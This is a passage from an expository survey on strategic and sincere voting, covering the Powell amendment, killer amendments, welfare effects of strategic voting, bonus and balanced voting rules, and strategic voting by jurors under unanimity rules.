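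When parties do hold together, knowing a few party positions is almost as good as knowing every member's. A Swedish vote on funding for the national riflemen's association shows what can happen when one position is unclear. The options were nothing, 470,000 crowns or 500,000 crowns. The Social Democrats preferred nothing and ranked the larger sum last, while the Liberals' ranking was uncertain. Two chambers voted separately and would settle any disagreement in a joint vote. After "nothing" lost in one chamber, 36 of the 39 Social Democrats there abstained, which let the larger sum beat the smaller by 37 to 32. The other chamber chose "nothing", and in the joint vote the larger sum beat "nothing" by 197 to 168. Kleiner and Moldovanu, who take the case from a 1978 study by Bjurulf and Niemi, say the smaller sum was the likely Condorcet winner. If the Social Democrats had known the joint total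 in advance, they would have done better to vote for the smaller sum.

Finally, parties employ whips, who ask members how they intend to vote and press them to follow the party line. Whips' counts are probably the best information anyone has, but a party has little reason to share them with its opponents. The counts also go out of date. Time magazine described a 1954 count in which the Republican whip and 15 assistants found 40 to 50 members ready to join the Democrats on a tax exemption. Four days later, after pressure from the leadership, nearly all the Republicans voted together.

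At best, then, members have good guesses about each other's preferences, which is less than common knowledge. How much this matters depends on the length of the agenda. With two votes, a member needs to know only which option would win each possible final vote. She can then pick the better of the two results, without knowing any colleague's ranking or what colleagues know about hers. With three votes, she must also predict how colleagues will vote in the second, which depends on what they expect in the third, and each further vote adds another layer. A short agenda therefore comes close to the complete-information case in a lopsided chamber, but it may not if the final vote looks close.

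### The Powell amendment

In 1956 a general bill for federal aid to education, which would have paid for school construction, reached the floor of the US House of Representatives for the first time. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to any state that did not comply with the Supreme Court's rulings that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The House adopted the amendment and then defeated the bill. The table also includes votes on similar bills in the next two Congresses. The figures come from Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* and its companion pages on the funding formula, the motion to recommit and the 1960 amendment, and from Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*.

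| Year | Question before the House | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Change the formula for dividing the money | 168 | 250 |
| 1956 | Adopt the Powell amendment | 225 | 192 |
| 1956 | Send the bill back and substitute the administration's programme | 158 | 262 |
| 1956 | Pass the amended bill | 194 | 224 |
| 1957 | Kill a bill without the amendment | 208 | 203 |
| 1960 | Adopt a Powell amendment | 218 | 181 |
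| 1960 | Pass the amended bill | 206 | 189 |

Political scientists call an amendment a "killer" if it turns a bill that would have passed into one that fails. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, this requires that a majority prefer the original bill to the status quo, a majority prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority prefer the status quo to the amended bill. These majority preferences form a cycle, so none of the three options is a Condorcet winner.

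In the usual account of 1956, three groups produced the cycle. Many southern Democrats wanted the money without desegregation and preferred no bill to the amended one. Many northern Democrats wanted both, but preferred a bill without the amendment to nothing. Opponents of federal aid, mostly Republicans, wanted no bill at all. If all this was common knowledge and everyone voted by backward induction, the amendment should have failed. Everyone would have foreseen that the amended bill would lose, so a vote for the amendment was in effect a vote for no bill. Northern Democrats would have joined the southerners in rejecting it, and the original bill would have passed. Only 17 of the amendment's 225 supporters needed to switch sides to defeat it.

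William Riker, the political scientist who made the case famous, concluded that some members voted strategically and others did not. In *Assuming irrational actors*, Mackie (2003) distinguishes two versions of his account. In the first, either there was a genuine cycle or opponents of school aid voted for the amendment strategically, to sink the bill. In the second, Riker dropped the claim about a cycle, revised his estimates of members' preferences, and explained why supporters of both aid and desegregation had not voted against the amendment to save the bill. He argued that their constituents would not have accepted a vote against desegregation, whatever its purpose.

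In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) model legislators who care about both the policy and how their votes look at home. Two members who judge opinion in the House equally well can vote differently because they represent different constituencies. Members still calculate strategically, but they act on their own beliefs about opinion in the House and in their constituencies, so the model is not strictly one of complete information.

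Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990) instead treated the school construction votes as a game of incomplete information. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, they also questioned whether most southern Democrats had supported the bill. Suppose a northern Democrat values the amended bill at 1, the original at 0.6 and no bill at 0. If the original is certain to pass, she should support the amendment only if the amended bill has more than a 60 per cent chance of passing. If the original has only an even chance, voting against the amendment has an expected value of 0.3, so she should support the amendment if the amended bill's chance is above 30 per cent. She can therefore vote for the amendment without being naive or afraid of her constituents.

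The later votes make such a gamble look reasonable. The amended bill of 1956 would have passed if 16 opponents had switched. An unamended bill failed in 1957, and an amended one passed in 1960. Elections changed the membership between those years, so these results are only rough evidence of what members could have expected in 1956.

The events of 1957 also weaken Riker's explanation. *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, in the Clarence Mitchell Papers, records that the House rejected an anti-segregation amendment that year before the bill died anyway. Mackie points out that the same legislators who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 now did so, which is hard to explain if their constituents would not tolerate strategic voting, but easier if the legislators had been uncertain in 1956 and had learned from the result.

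Other evidence favours Riker. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that Evans and colleagues found whip counts in which many southern Democrats were "yes" or "leaning yes" on a straight vote, enough for the original bill to pass easily. The danger was also publicly known four months before the vote, when a newspaper comment titled *The Powell Amendment* described the school building proposal as slowly being strangled in committee by Powell's idea.

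Clinton and Meirowitz tested whether members expected the amendment to kill the bill. If they did, they should have treated a vote for the amendment as a vote for no bill. Using 173,598 individual votes from the three Congresses, Clinton and Meirowitz estimated the policy that each group seemed to associate with each choice, on a left-right scale and a civil-rights scale. They assumed that members' preferences stayed fixed and that every defeat of school aid led to the same policy. A model in which the amendment and "no bill" could differ fitted the votes much better than one that required them to be the same. Republicans came closest to treating them as the same, though the estimates for Democrats were imprecise. Members therefore very likely knew that the amendment endangered the bill, but there is no strong evidence that they knew it would kill it, as the complete-information account requires.

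### Bonn, Berlin and a Swiss pension reform

In June 1991 the German parliament, then meeting in Bonn, chose a seat of government for the reunified country. It used the successive procedure with four options, some of which split parliament and government between cities. Kleiner and Moldovanu cite the vote as a famous case in which the likely Condorcet winner, Bonn, lost.

Most of the reasons for assuming complete information did not apply. The question had never come up in this form, and the divided parties left members free to choose. A supporter of Bonn who was offered a compromise had to guess how several hundred colleagues ranked the remaining options. She should reject the compromise if she expected Bonn to win the last vote, but she might do better to accept it if she expected Berlin to win.

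The claim that Bonn was the Condorcet winner is hard to reconcile with the result, however. A Condorcet winner should win any last vote it reaches, but Berlin won the last vote, which was between the two cities, by 338 to 320. For the claim to be right, about ten members who preferred Bonn must have voted for Berlin. They might have done so to be seen supporting the historic capital, but uncertainty about their colleagues' preferences would not have given them a reason to.

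A Swiss vote on pensions for married women is a clearer example of how private preferences can affect an outcome. Kleiner and Moldovanu take the example from a 1998 study by Senti. The chamber that represents the cantons had three options: the status quo, which tied a wife's benefits mainly to her husband's contributions; a moderate reform; and a radical reform that would make pensions individual. The radical reform beat the moderate one 24 to 19, then lost to the status quo 30 to 13.

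With single-peaked preferences, anyone who prefers the radical reform to the moderate one also prefers it to the status quo. At least 11 of the 24 members who supported the radical reform in the first vote must therefore have voted strategically, presumably to eliminate the moderate reform, which Senti considers the Condorcet winner. Under complete information, genuine supporters of the radical reform would have anticipated this, and three of them could have saved the moderate reform by voting for it. Only 43 members took part in each vote, so even in a small chamber, members may not know enough about one another's preferences to protect a Condorcet winner. But the genuine supporters may also have foreseen the danger and voted for the radical reform anyway, to make their position clear.

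### How often legislators vote strategically

Researchers who look beyond famous cases seldom find strategic voting. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, traced 76 amendments that people had described as killers in the 103rd and 104th Congresses (1993 to 1996). He could not attribute any bill's defeat to one of them, and he found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

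Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched a longer period for killer amendments. Between 1953 and 2004, the House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote, 26 of them after adopting an amendment by roll call. Using statistical tests and case studies, they identified five likely killer amendments, including the Powell amendment. Successful killer amendments should be rare if members vote strategically to block them, so this small count cannot establish that strategic voting is rare. Wilkerson's finding is stronger evidence because he looked for the strategic votes themselves.

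Kleiner and Moldovanu add two sets of votes in which members seem to have voted sincerely. The first comes from a 1994 study by Ladha, who selected 200 votes from more than 8,000 in Congress, in series where successive amendments moved steadily along the left-right scale. Support changed smoothly from one amendment to the next, without the large swings of the Swiss case. The second is the German stem cell decision, in which members voted on full liberalisation, then a ban, then a moderate liberalisation against the status quo. Only four of the eight possible patterns of three votes are consistent with sincere voting, and 539 of the 546 members who voted yes or no every time followed one of those four.

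Some evidence points the other way. Martin studied all the civil rights roll calls from the 83rd to the 102nd Congress and found that members gave heavy weight to what the other chamber and the Supreme Court would do. Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018), in *Backward Induction in the Wild?*, found that US senators who vote early because their names come early in the alphabet are less likely to side with most of their party. They concluded that these senators leave later colleagues to supply the votes the party needs. Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, found no such pattern in recent Congresses, in the House, in three state legislatures or in a more powerful test on the Senate, and identified limitations in the original analysis. The case for widespread strategic voting in the Senate now looks weak.

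### Why strategic votes are rare

One explanation is that legislators must justify their votes to constituents. If a member has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result, a strategic vote isn't worthwhile when the harm to her from explaining it exceeds a hundredth of the better policy's value to her. In *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, Groseclose and Milyo (2013) restate a stronger result from their 2010 work. If members care how they vote and can change their votes after seeing others' votes, then in the only possible equilibrium everyone votes as if their vote could not affect the result. Roughly, a member who sacrifices her public position to save a bill would prefer that a colleague do it, and she can change her vote in the hope that one will. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Milyo and Groseclose (2011) predict that strategic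 voting would become common if Congress voted in a fixed order.

This explanation also fits the type of issue on which killer amendments succeed. Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, examine what stops legislators from voting strategically to defeat these amendments, and add two cases from after the Civil War. All five successful killer amendments documented by then concerned race, an issue that voters followed closely and on which a strategic vote was hard to explain to them.

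Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated Sincerity*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve constituents. He proves that under complete information, if members choose which bills and amendments to propose and use an amendment procedure, sophisticated votes look exactly like sincere ones. In a simple case, the drafter of a bill makes sure that it would beat the status quo, and a rival offers an amendment only if the amended bill would too. Whichever version wins the first vote would then pass in the second, so members get what they appear to be voting for and have no reason to disguise their preferences. The Powell amendment does not fit this pattern if it really was a killer amendment.

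Kleiner and Moldovanu argue that voting on the extremes first makes sincere voting safe even when preferences are private. They cite Rasch's survey of parliamentary rules, which lists 16 European legislatures that follow this practice, including Germany's and the European Parliament. The US Congress instead leaves the status quo for the last vote, even when the status quo is at one end of the scale. The order of votes therefore explains the German results better than it explains Wilkerson's.

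The explanations make different assumptions about what members know, and they predict strategic votes in different circumstances.

| Explanation | What members know about each other | When strategic votes should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents expect reasons | Much or little | When the vote is secret or the issue obscure |
| Members choose a safe agenda | Everyone's preferences | When someone else fixes the agenda |
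| Extremes come first | Only that preferences are single-peaked | When the middle option comes up too early |

A long record of sincere-looking votes is what complete information would produce if Austen-Smith is right, but Kleiner and Moldovanu's account implies that members could produce the same record while knowing very little about each other. Even clear cases of strategic voting may not settle the question. Caldeira and colleagues identified 18 cases in 1982 alone that the Supreme Court would have heard if judges had voted sincerely, but declined because judges feared the eventual ruling. Judges cast these votes in private, which fits the first explanation, but declining to hear a case is also the middle option and comes up first, which fits the third.

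Roll calls are poor evidence for choosing between these explanations, mainly because nobody observes the preferences behind them. Clinton and Meirowitz note that researchers usually infer preferences from other votes, with methods that generally assume those votes are sincere. A legislature also works through each agenda only once, whereas an experimenter can run the same game many times. The most informative votes often never take place. After the House amended the school construction bill, for example, it never voted on the original against the status quo, so nobody can check directly whether the original would have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins know of one exception, a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, which came to a vote in its original form two months after an amendment had killed it.

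They also point out that a threatened amendment can keep a bill from reaching the floor. If the bill's sponsors withdraw it because they foresee losing, there is no roll call to study, even though they may have based that decision on very good knowledge of their colleagues' preferences.

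## Votes on which some members care more than others

Electing a Condorcet winner can lower total welfare if its supporters care very little about the result and its opponents care a great deal. The defeat of a Condorcet winner is therefore not always a failure, though it looked like one in both the budget committee and the Swiss pension vote.

Under complete information, votes don't reflect how much members care, because members can see where each choice leads and need only their rankings to compare the results. When preferences were private in the budget committee, the first vote became a choice between gambles, so how much a member valued their second choice mattered too. This lowered total utility in that case, but Lehtinen argues that letting strength of preference affect votes is usually beneficial.

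### When uncertainty helps and when it hurts

In two of Lehtinen's examples, three members vote between *x* and *y*, and then between the winner and *z*. The table gives the payoffs for the members, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Example | Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | *y* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | *z* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
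| 2 | *x* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | *y* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | *z* | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

In Example 1, *y* is the Condorcet winner, and the members would elect it under complete information. Suppose instead that all three members think *x* would beat *z* with probability 0.9, and *y* would beat *z* with probability 0.7. To Ana, a vote for *x* is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a vote for *y* is worth 0.7. Ben's calculation is the same, and Cleo prefers *x* anyway. So *x* wins both votes unanimously, and the total is 2.8 instead of 2.0.

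Ana and Ben each end up 0.1 worse off than if they had voted sincerely, while Cleo gains 1. They voted for *x* because it was nearly as good for them as *y* and looked safer, not out of consideration for Cleo. If *x* had been worth only 0.7 to each of them, they would have voted for *y*, even though *x* would still have had the higher total.

In Example 2, *x* is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest total. The members wrongly give *x* only a 0.3 chance of beating *z*, and they give *y* a 0.7 chance. A vote for *x* is then worth 0.3 to Ana and a vote for *y* is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so she joins Ben in voting for *y*. Option *y* then beats *z*, for a total of 1.9. With complete information, *x* would have won, for a total of 2.0. Lehtinen calls such consequences catastrophic. That is fair from Cleo's point of view, since her payoff drops from 1 to 0, but the total falls by only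 0.1, compared with a gain of 0.8 in Example 1.

Lehtinen assigns these members their beliefs, and they maximise expected utility given those beliefs. They are not in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because their beliefs need not come from a common prior over types and their strategies need not be best responses to one another. The examples show that uncertainty can raise or lower welfare, but not which happens more often.

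### Simulated votes with noisy information

To find out, Lehtinen simulated votes among 201 people, with 10,000 votes for each combination of assumptions. Each voter was equally likely to have any of the six rankings, and payoffs came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Because voters who knew only this would all vote sincerely, Lehtinen gave each of them a private, noisy signal of how the others compared *x* with *z*, and another for *y* and *z*. If *n* voters prefer *x* to *z*, a voter's signal is

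$$S=\frac{2n-201}{\sqrt{201}}+\sigma r,$$

where *r* is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The voter then believes that *x* would beat *z* with probability

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 108 of the 201 prefer *x* to *z*, and a voter's random draw happens to be zero. With σ at 0.4 she is 99 per cent sure that *x* would win. With σ at 1.6, the noisiest case, she is only 64 per cent sure.

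Lehtinen compared the average payoff when everyone voted this way with the average when everyone voted sincerely. He also varied how much voters liked their second choices. At one extreme, voters valued their second choice the same on average, whichever option it was. At the other, voters who ranked *x* second placed it, on average, three-quarters of the way from their worst option to their best, while those who ranked *y* second placed it a quarter of the way up.

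Without differences in intensity, strategic and sincere voting gave almost identical averages. As the differences grew, strategic voting increasingly outperformed sincere voting. All the averages in this comparison lay between 0.51 and 0.535. The scale is narrow because a randomly chosen option would average 0.5, and *x* winning every time would average only about 0.54 even in the most favourable case. Complete information gave lower averages than noisy information, and the highest averages came from very noisy signals combined with large differences in intensity.

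That last result differs from Example 2, where bad information did the harm, because in a large group mistaken beliefs push some voters towards *x* and others towards *y*, and largely cancel out. Differences in intensity don't cancel. Lehtinen illustrates this with 29 voters, of whom 16 prefer *y* to *x* and 13 prefer *x* to *y*. The payoffs sum to 15.43 for *x* and 13.88 for *y*. One voter who prefers *x* to *y* votes strategically for *y*, but four who prefer *y* to *x* vote strategically for *x*. Two of the four rank *y* first and like *x* nearly as much, valuing it at 0.72 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two rank *z* first and *x* last. They vote for *x* because they expect *z* to have a better chance against *x* than against *y*, and they value *y* too little (0.42 and 0.03) to vote for it instead. Option *x* wins by 16 to 13 and then beats *z* by 15 to 14.

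The benefit of strategic voting depends on the agenda. Under a successive procedure that starts with *x*, strategic voting lowered the average payoff when few people felt strongly about *x* and the differences in intensity were large. The benefit also depends on strategic voting being widespread. Lehtinen warns that if only some types of voter act strategically, the votes that would balance theirs are missing, and welfare may fall. This is a serious limitation, because researchers have rarely found strategic votes in legislatures. Lehtinen also deliberately made close contests far more common in the simulations than in real voting, to study the effects of strategic voting rather than its frequency.

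All of this assumes that one person's payoffs are comparable with another's. If Cleo's payoffs in Example 1 were a hundredth of their stated size, everyone would vote as before, but *x* would total 1.81 against 2.0 for *y*, so the strategic votes would have lowered welfare. Strategic voting depends on how a voter's second choice compares with her own best and worst options, not on how much she cares compared with other people. Lehtinen tested the problem by halving the range of payoffs for some groups and raising it by half for others. Strategic voting still did better, but these tests cover differences of three to one, not a hundred to one. He accepts that on a purely ordinal measure, strategic voting should be expected to do harm, but argues that if intensities matter to individuals, they should matter to the group. He defends comparisons between people as legitimate in voting theory in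 a later article, *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen 2015).

### Whether to reason from being pivotal

Lehtinen's voters also do not infer anything about their colleagues from assuming that their own votes are pivotal. He considers this inference irrational because it can lead a voter with a poor idea of how preferences are distributed to vote strategically and end up worse off than if she had voted sincerely.

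The usual reply is that she need not believe that she is pivotal. Her vote affects her payoff only when it changes the result, so all other cases drop out of the comparison:

$$E[u\mid A]-E[u\mid B]=\Pr(\text{pivotal})\times\big(E[u\mid A,\text{pivotal}]-E[u\mid B,\text{pivotal}]\big).$$

In the earlier committee, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B were equally likely, and a second choice was worth 0.6. An A-B-C member who uses these original probabilities expects A to beat C five times in nine and B to beat C eight times in nine. A vote for A then seems worth 0.56 and a vote for B 0.53, so she votes for A. But when her colleagues split, A gives her 0.5 on average and B gives her 0.6, whether other A-B-C members vote for A or for B. Her colleagues split four times in nine, so ignoring what a split implies lowers her average payoff by about 0.04.

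The reply is right about what a well-informed voter should do. Poor information can hurt a voter under either method. In Example 2, Ana drew no inference from being pivotal, yet she still gave up her favourite and gained nothing. But the group can end up worse off when each member reasons better. When all three members rank A first, they elect A if they ignore the inference and B if they act on it.

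### A bonus vote

Instead of relying on uncertainty, a committee can adopt a rule designed to measure how much its members care. The rule has to make members give something up to show that they care, because if the committee simply asked, everyone could claim to care a great deal.

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let members decide how to spread their votes over several yes-or-no decisions. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella 2011) analyses a simplified version in which each member has one regular vote per proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them. Suppose Ana and Ben each value passing a proposal at 0.2, and Cleo values defeating it at 0.9. If Cleo uses her bonus vote here and the others save theirs, the vote is tied at two all and a coin toss decides. The expected total value is then 0.65, compared with 0.4 if the majority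 wins.

Casella assumes that members know their own valuations of all the proposals but not their colleagues', and that valuations are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric between support and opposition. An equilibrium always exists in which everyone votes sincerely and casts the bonus vote on the proposal they care about most. Waiting has no advantage, because each member expects the same competition from others' bonus votes on every proposal.

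A bonus vote improves a member's chances on one decision but worsens them on the rest, since colleagues have bonus votes too. It therefore helps only if the decision she cares about most matters sufficiently more than the average one. With an odd number of members *n* and *T* proposals, a suitably small bonus vote beats simple majority rule if

$$\frac{\text{expected highest intensity}}{\text{expected average intensity}}>\frac{T(n+1)}{T(n-1)+2}.$$

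If intensities are uniform between 0 and 1 and there are three proposals, the left side is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. With three members, the right side is also 1.5, so the bonus vote gains nothing. With five members, the right side falls to 1.29, and the bonus vote helps. An even-sized committee can always gain, because simple majority rule leaves tied votes to chance and bonus votes can settle them in favour of the side that cares more.

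A chair who sets the order of the proposals can reveal something about her preferences. With three members and two proposals, there is an equilibrium in which the chair always puts her top priority first and spends her bonus vote on it. Her colleagues know this, and spend their own bonus votes on that proposal only if they value it at least one and a half times as much as the other, so each does so with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. There is also an equilibrium in which the order reveals nothing about her preferences. Partial knowledge of one member's preferences can therefore change how the others vote, but in every case Casella calculated, the effect on total welfare was very small.

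Casella tested this with 112 students at New York University, in groups of three or four that voted on three proposals at a time. Either a computer or a student acting as chair chose the order of the proposals. When the computer chose, students used the bonus vote differently from the equilibrium prediction in 8 per cent of rounds. When a chair chose, they deviated in 10 per cent of rounds from the equilibrium in which the order conveys no information, and in 15 per cent from those in which it fully reveals the chair's priority. About 40 per cent of chairs always put their top priority in the same position, but their colleagues mostly failed to respond. None of the 19 groups had all its later chairs copy a chair who had kept to one position.

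The mistakes reduced payoffs only slightly. In theory, with the bonus vote, groups of four should obtain 91 per cent of the possible gain over random decisions, compared with 80 per cent without it, while groups of three should obtain 92 per cent either way. The students' payoffs were close to these predictions whoever set the order, and chairs gained less than 1 per cent over their colleagues. Most students cast the bonus vote on the proposal they valued most, which was enough to keep payoffs close to the predictions. If they had cast it on the one they valued least, the share of the possible gain would have been 12 per cent lower in groups of three and 20 per cent lower in groups of four.

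### Giving up a vote on the details

Balanced Voting applies a similar trade-off to two linked decisions. Wickramage (2014) illustrates it with nuclear power in *Balanced voting*, a thesis that builds on joint work with Hans Gersbach. A society first votes on whether to keep nuclear power, and then on how to do so, such as by building new plants or upgrading old ones. Those who abstain from the first vote or lose it may vote in the second, but the winners may not. If this would leave nobody to vote in one of the stages, everyone votes in both.

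Each member gets 1 if the group chooses the version they prefer within the winning direction, plus an extra payoff if their favoured direction wins. The extra payoff is above 1 for members with a strong inclination and below 1 for those with a weak one. When preferences are private and the weak inclinations are weak enough (at most 0.75 in a committee of three), Wickramage finds a single equilibrium, in which strongly inclined members vote in the first stage, weakly inclined members abstain, and everyone who votes does so sincerely. In a sufficiently large group, this equilibrium gives higher utilitarian welfare than both simple majority rule and a version of storable votes.

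Wickramage applies Balanced Voting to a 2009 survey of European opinion, treating a wish for more or fewer nuclear plants as a strong inclination. On that reading, Swedes would have kept nuclear power by 52 per cent to 40 under majority rule, but ended it by 36 to 25 under Balanced Voting. The survey did not measure intensity directly, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the rule than as a prediction of what Sweden would have done.

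The orderly pattern may not hold if a three-member committee's preferences are observable. Members still vote sincerely in the second stage, but the first stage may have several equilibria. Strongly inclined members may abstain in that stage, and weakly inclined ones may vote against the direction they favour. Wickramage does not compare welfare in these cases, but the payoffs allow a comparison.

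Suppose all three members lean towards nuclear power, which gives Ana and Ben an extra payoff of 2 each and Cleo 0.6. Ana and Ben want new plants, and Cleo wants to upgrade old ones. If the committee gave up nuclear power, Ana and Ben would choose solar and Cleo wind. With private preferences, Ana and Ben vote for nuclear power and win, and Cleo, who abstained, then chooses the upgrade on her own. The total payoff is 5.6. With observable preferences, Ana and Ben can safely abstain. Cleo won't vote against nuclear power, because Ana and Ben would then choose solar and leave her with nothing. The committee keeps nuclear power and builds new plants, and the total rises to 6.6.

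In another version of the example, the extra payoffs fall to 1.2 for Ana and Ben and 0.2 for Cleo, and all three would choose solar if they gave up nuclear power. When preferences are private, the members vote as before, for a total payoff of 3.6. When preferences are observable, Cleo votes against nuclear power because she gets solar if she wins and a say in what happens to the plants if she loses. One of the other two, say Ben, abstains to keep a vote for the second stage, which leaves Ana and Cleo tied. A coin toss then decides, so the committee gives up nuclear power half the time even though all three members lean towards keeping it. The expected total payoff is 3.55, slightly less than with private preferences.

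## Juries and committees that pool evidence

The committees discussed so far mostly voted on matters of taste. Each member knew which budget or pension reform she preferred and was unsure only about her colleagues. Jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent are instead unsure about the facts, and their colleagues' votes carry information about them. What jurors know about each other's preferences still matters, especially if they talk before voting.

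### The jury theorem and the pivotal juror

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each juror independently reaches the right view with the same probability, above one half, and votes accordingly. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) states that a majority is then more likely to be right than any one juror, and that its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the three medical experts. In a group of 10,001 people who are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

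The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that jurors vote as their own evidence suggests. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that voting this way may not be a Nash equilibrium, even when all the jurors want the same result.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo are the jurors and that conviction requires all three votes. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror privately receives a signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is 70 per cent accurate, and each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. One guilty signal and one innocent signal cancel out, so only the difference *d* between the numbers of guilty and innocent signals matters:

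$$\Pr(\text{guilty})=\frac{0.7^{d}}{0.7^{d}+0.3^{d}}.$$

Ana's signal is "innocent", which on its own puts the probability of guilt at 30 per cent. But conviction requires a unanimous vote, so her vote is pivotal only if Ben and Cleo both vote to convict. If they vote according to their signals, both must have received "guilty" signals. With two "guilty" signals and one "innocent", the probability of guilt is 70 per cent, so Ana should vote to convict despite her own signal.

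Under majority rule, these jurors can safely follow their signals. Ana is pivotal only if Ben and Cleo split, in which case their signals cancel out and she should follow her own. But majority rule doesn't always remove the problem. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people vote on whether to tighten pandemic restrictions. Each receives a "high risk" signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. With three voters and an even prior, the other two split with probability 0.18 if the risk is high and 0.48 if it is low. A split is therefore strong enough evidence of low risk that even a voter with a "high risk" signal should put the probability of high risk at only 46 per cent and vote against the restrictions.

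Voting in turn may not help either. When Cleo votes at the same time as Ana and Ben, she already chooses her vote by assuming that theirs make hers decisive. If she votes last, she knows how they voted, but her vote still affects the result only when it is decisive.

### Unanimous verdicts

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, work out what happens under a unanimity rule when every juror reasons as Ana does. The jurors cannot all vote to convict regardless of their signals, because those votes would then carry no information, and a juror with an innocent signal would do better to follow it. In the equilibrium they study, jurors with a guilty signal vote to convict, and those with an innocent signal vote to convict with probability σ. This probability leaves a juror with an innocent signal indifferent between the two votes. With *n* jurors and the same 70 per cent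 signals, it satisfies

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\left(\frac{0.7+0.3\sigma}{0.3+0.7\sigma}\right)^{n-1}=1.$$

The fraction in brackets compares how often a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with how often she votes to convict an innocent one. σ is 0.31 with three jurors and 0.82 with twelve. The table shows the resulting errors.

| Jurors | Rule | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
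|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Majority | By their signals | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | Unanimity | By their signals | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 | Unanimity | In equilibrium | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 11 | Majority | By their signals | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 12 | Unanimity | By their signals | under 0.001% | 98.6% |
| 12 | Unanimity | In equilibrium | 20.7% | 47.8% |
| Very many | Unanimity | In equilibrium | 22.7% | 47.0% |

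If jurors voted according to their signals, a unanimity rule would almost never convict the innocent, but it would acquit nearly all the guilty. Strategic voting removes much of this protection for the innocent, and a larger jury then convicts more innocent people. With twelve jurors and an even prior, however, strategic voting lowers the total error rate from 49 to 34 per cent, because the jurors share an aim and are compensating for a rule that favours acquittal. Most of the remaining error comes from the unanimity rule.

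Real jurors should want more certainty than "more likely than not". If they convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90 per cent, Ana's problem does not arise in a jury of three, since 70 per cent is too low to convict. It does arise in a jury of twelve, where eleven guilty signals far outweigh one innocent signal. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999), a survey of this literature, compares voting rules for twelve jurors with a 90 per cent standard and signals that are 80 per cent accurate. Unanimity produces more errors of both kinds than a simple majority of seven. Innocent defendants run the greatest risk when three votes are enough to convict, and no risk when one vote is enough. With a one-vote rule, a juror is pivotal only if nobody else votes to convict. If her colleagues never vote to convict, she has only her own signal to go on. Even a guilty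 signal makes guilt only 80 per cent likely, which is below her standard, so she votes to acquit too.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these predictions on groups that faced a similar decision. The experiment varied the group's size (three or six), its voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether it deliberated before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own signal pointed to innocence. This roughly fits Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. With an even prior, signals that are correct 70 per cent of the time and a "more likely than not" standard, the model predicts such votes from 31 per cent of people with innocent signals in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. According to the 1999 survey, participants behaved as if they were responding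 well to how the others were voting, but with some random error.

The model's jury acquits whenever it fails to agree, but many real juries must also be unanimous to acquit, and a hung jury can lead to a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds both features to the model. Ana is now pivotal if Ben and Cleo both vote to convict or both vote to acquit, so she can no longer infer from being pivotal that the defendant is probably guilty. With "more likely than not" jurors who follow their signals, 93 per cent of verdicts are eventually correct. If Ana has an innocent signal and the other two vote to convict, her vote to acquit leads to a retrial that will be right 93 per cent of the time. A vote to convict would be right only 70 per cent of the time, so she does better to follow her signal.

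These retrials use a lot of evidence. Twelve jurors who follow signals that are correct 70 per cent of the time are unanimous about once in 72 trials, so a verdict takes about 870 jurors on average. The survey points out that a single majority vote among that many would produce fewer errors of both kinds. With juries of three, however, retrials are more accurate than a single majority vote. They take about eight jurors per verdict and are wrong 7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a majority vote among nine.

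### Large electorates

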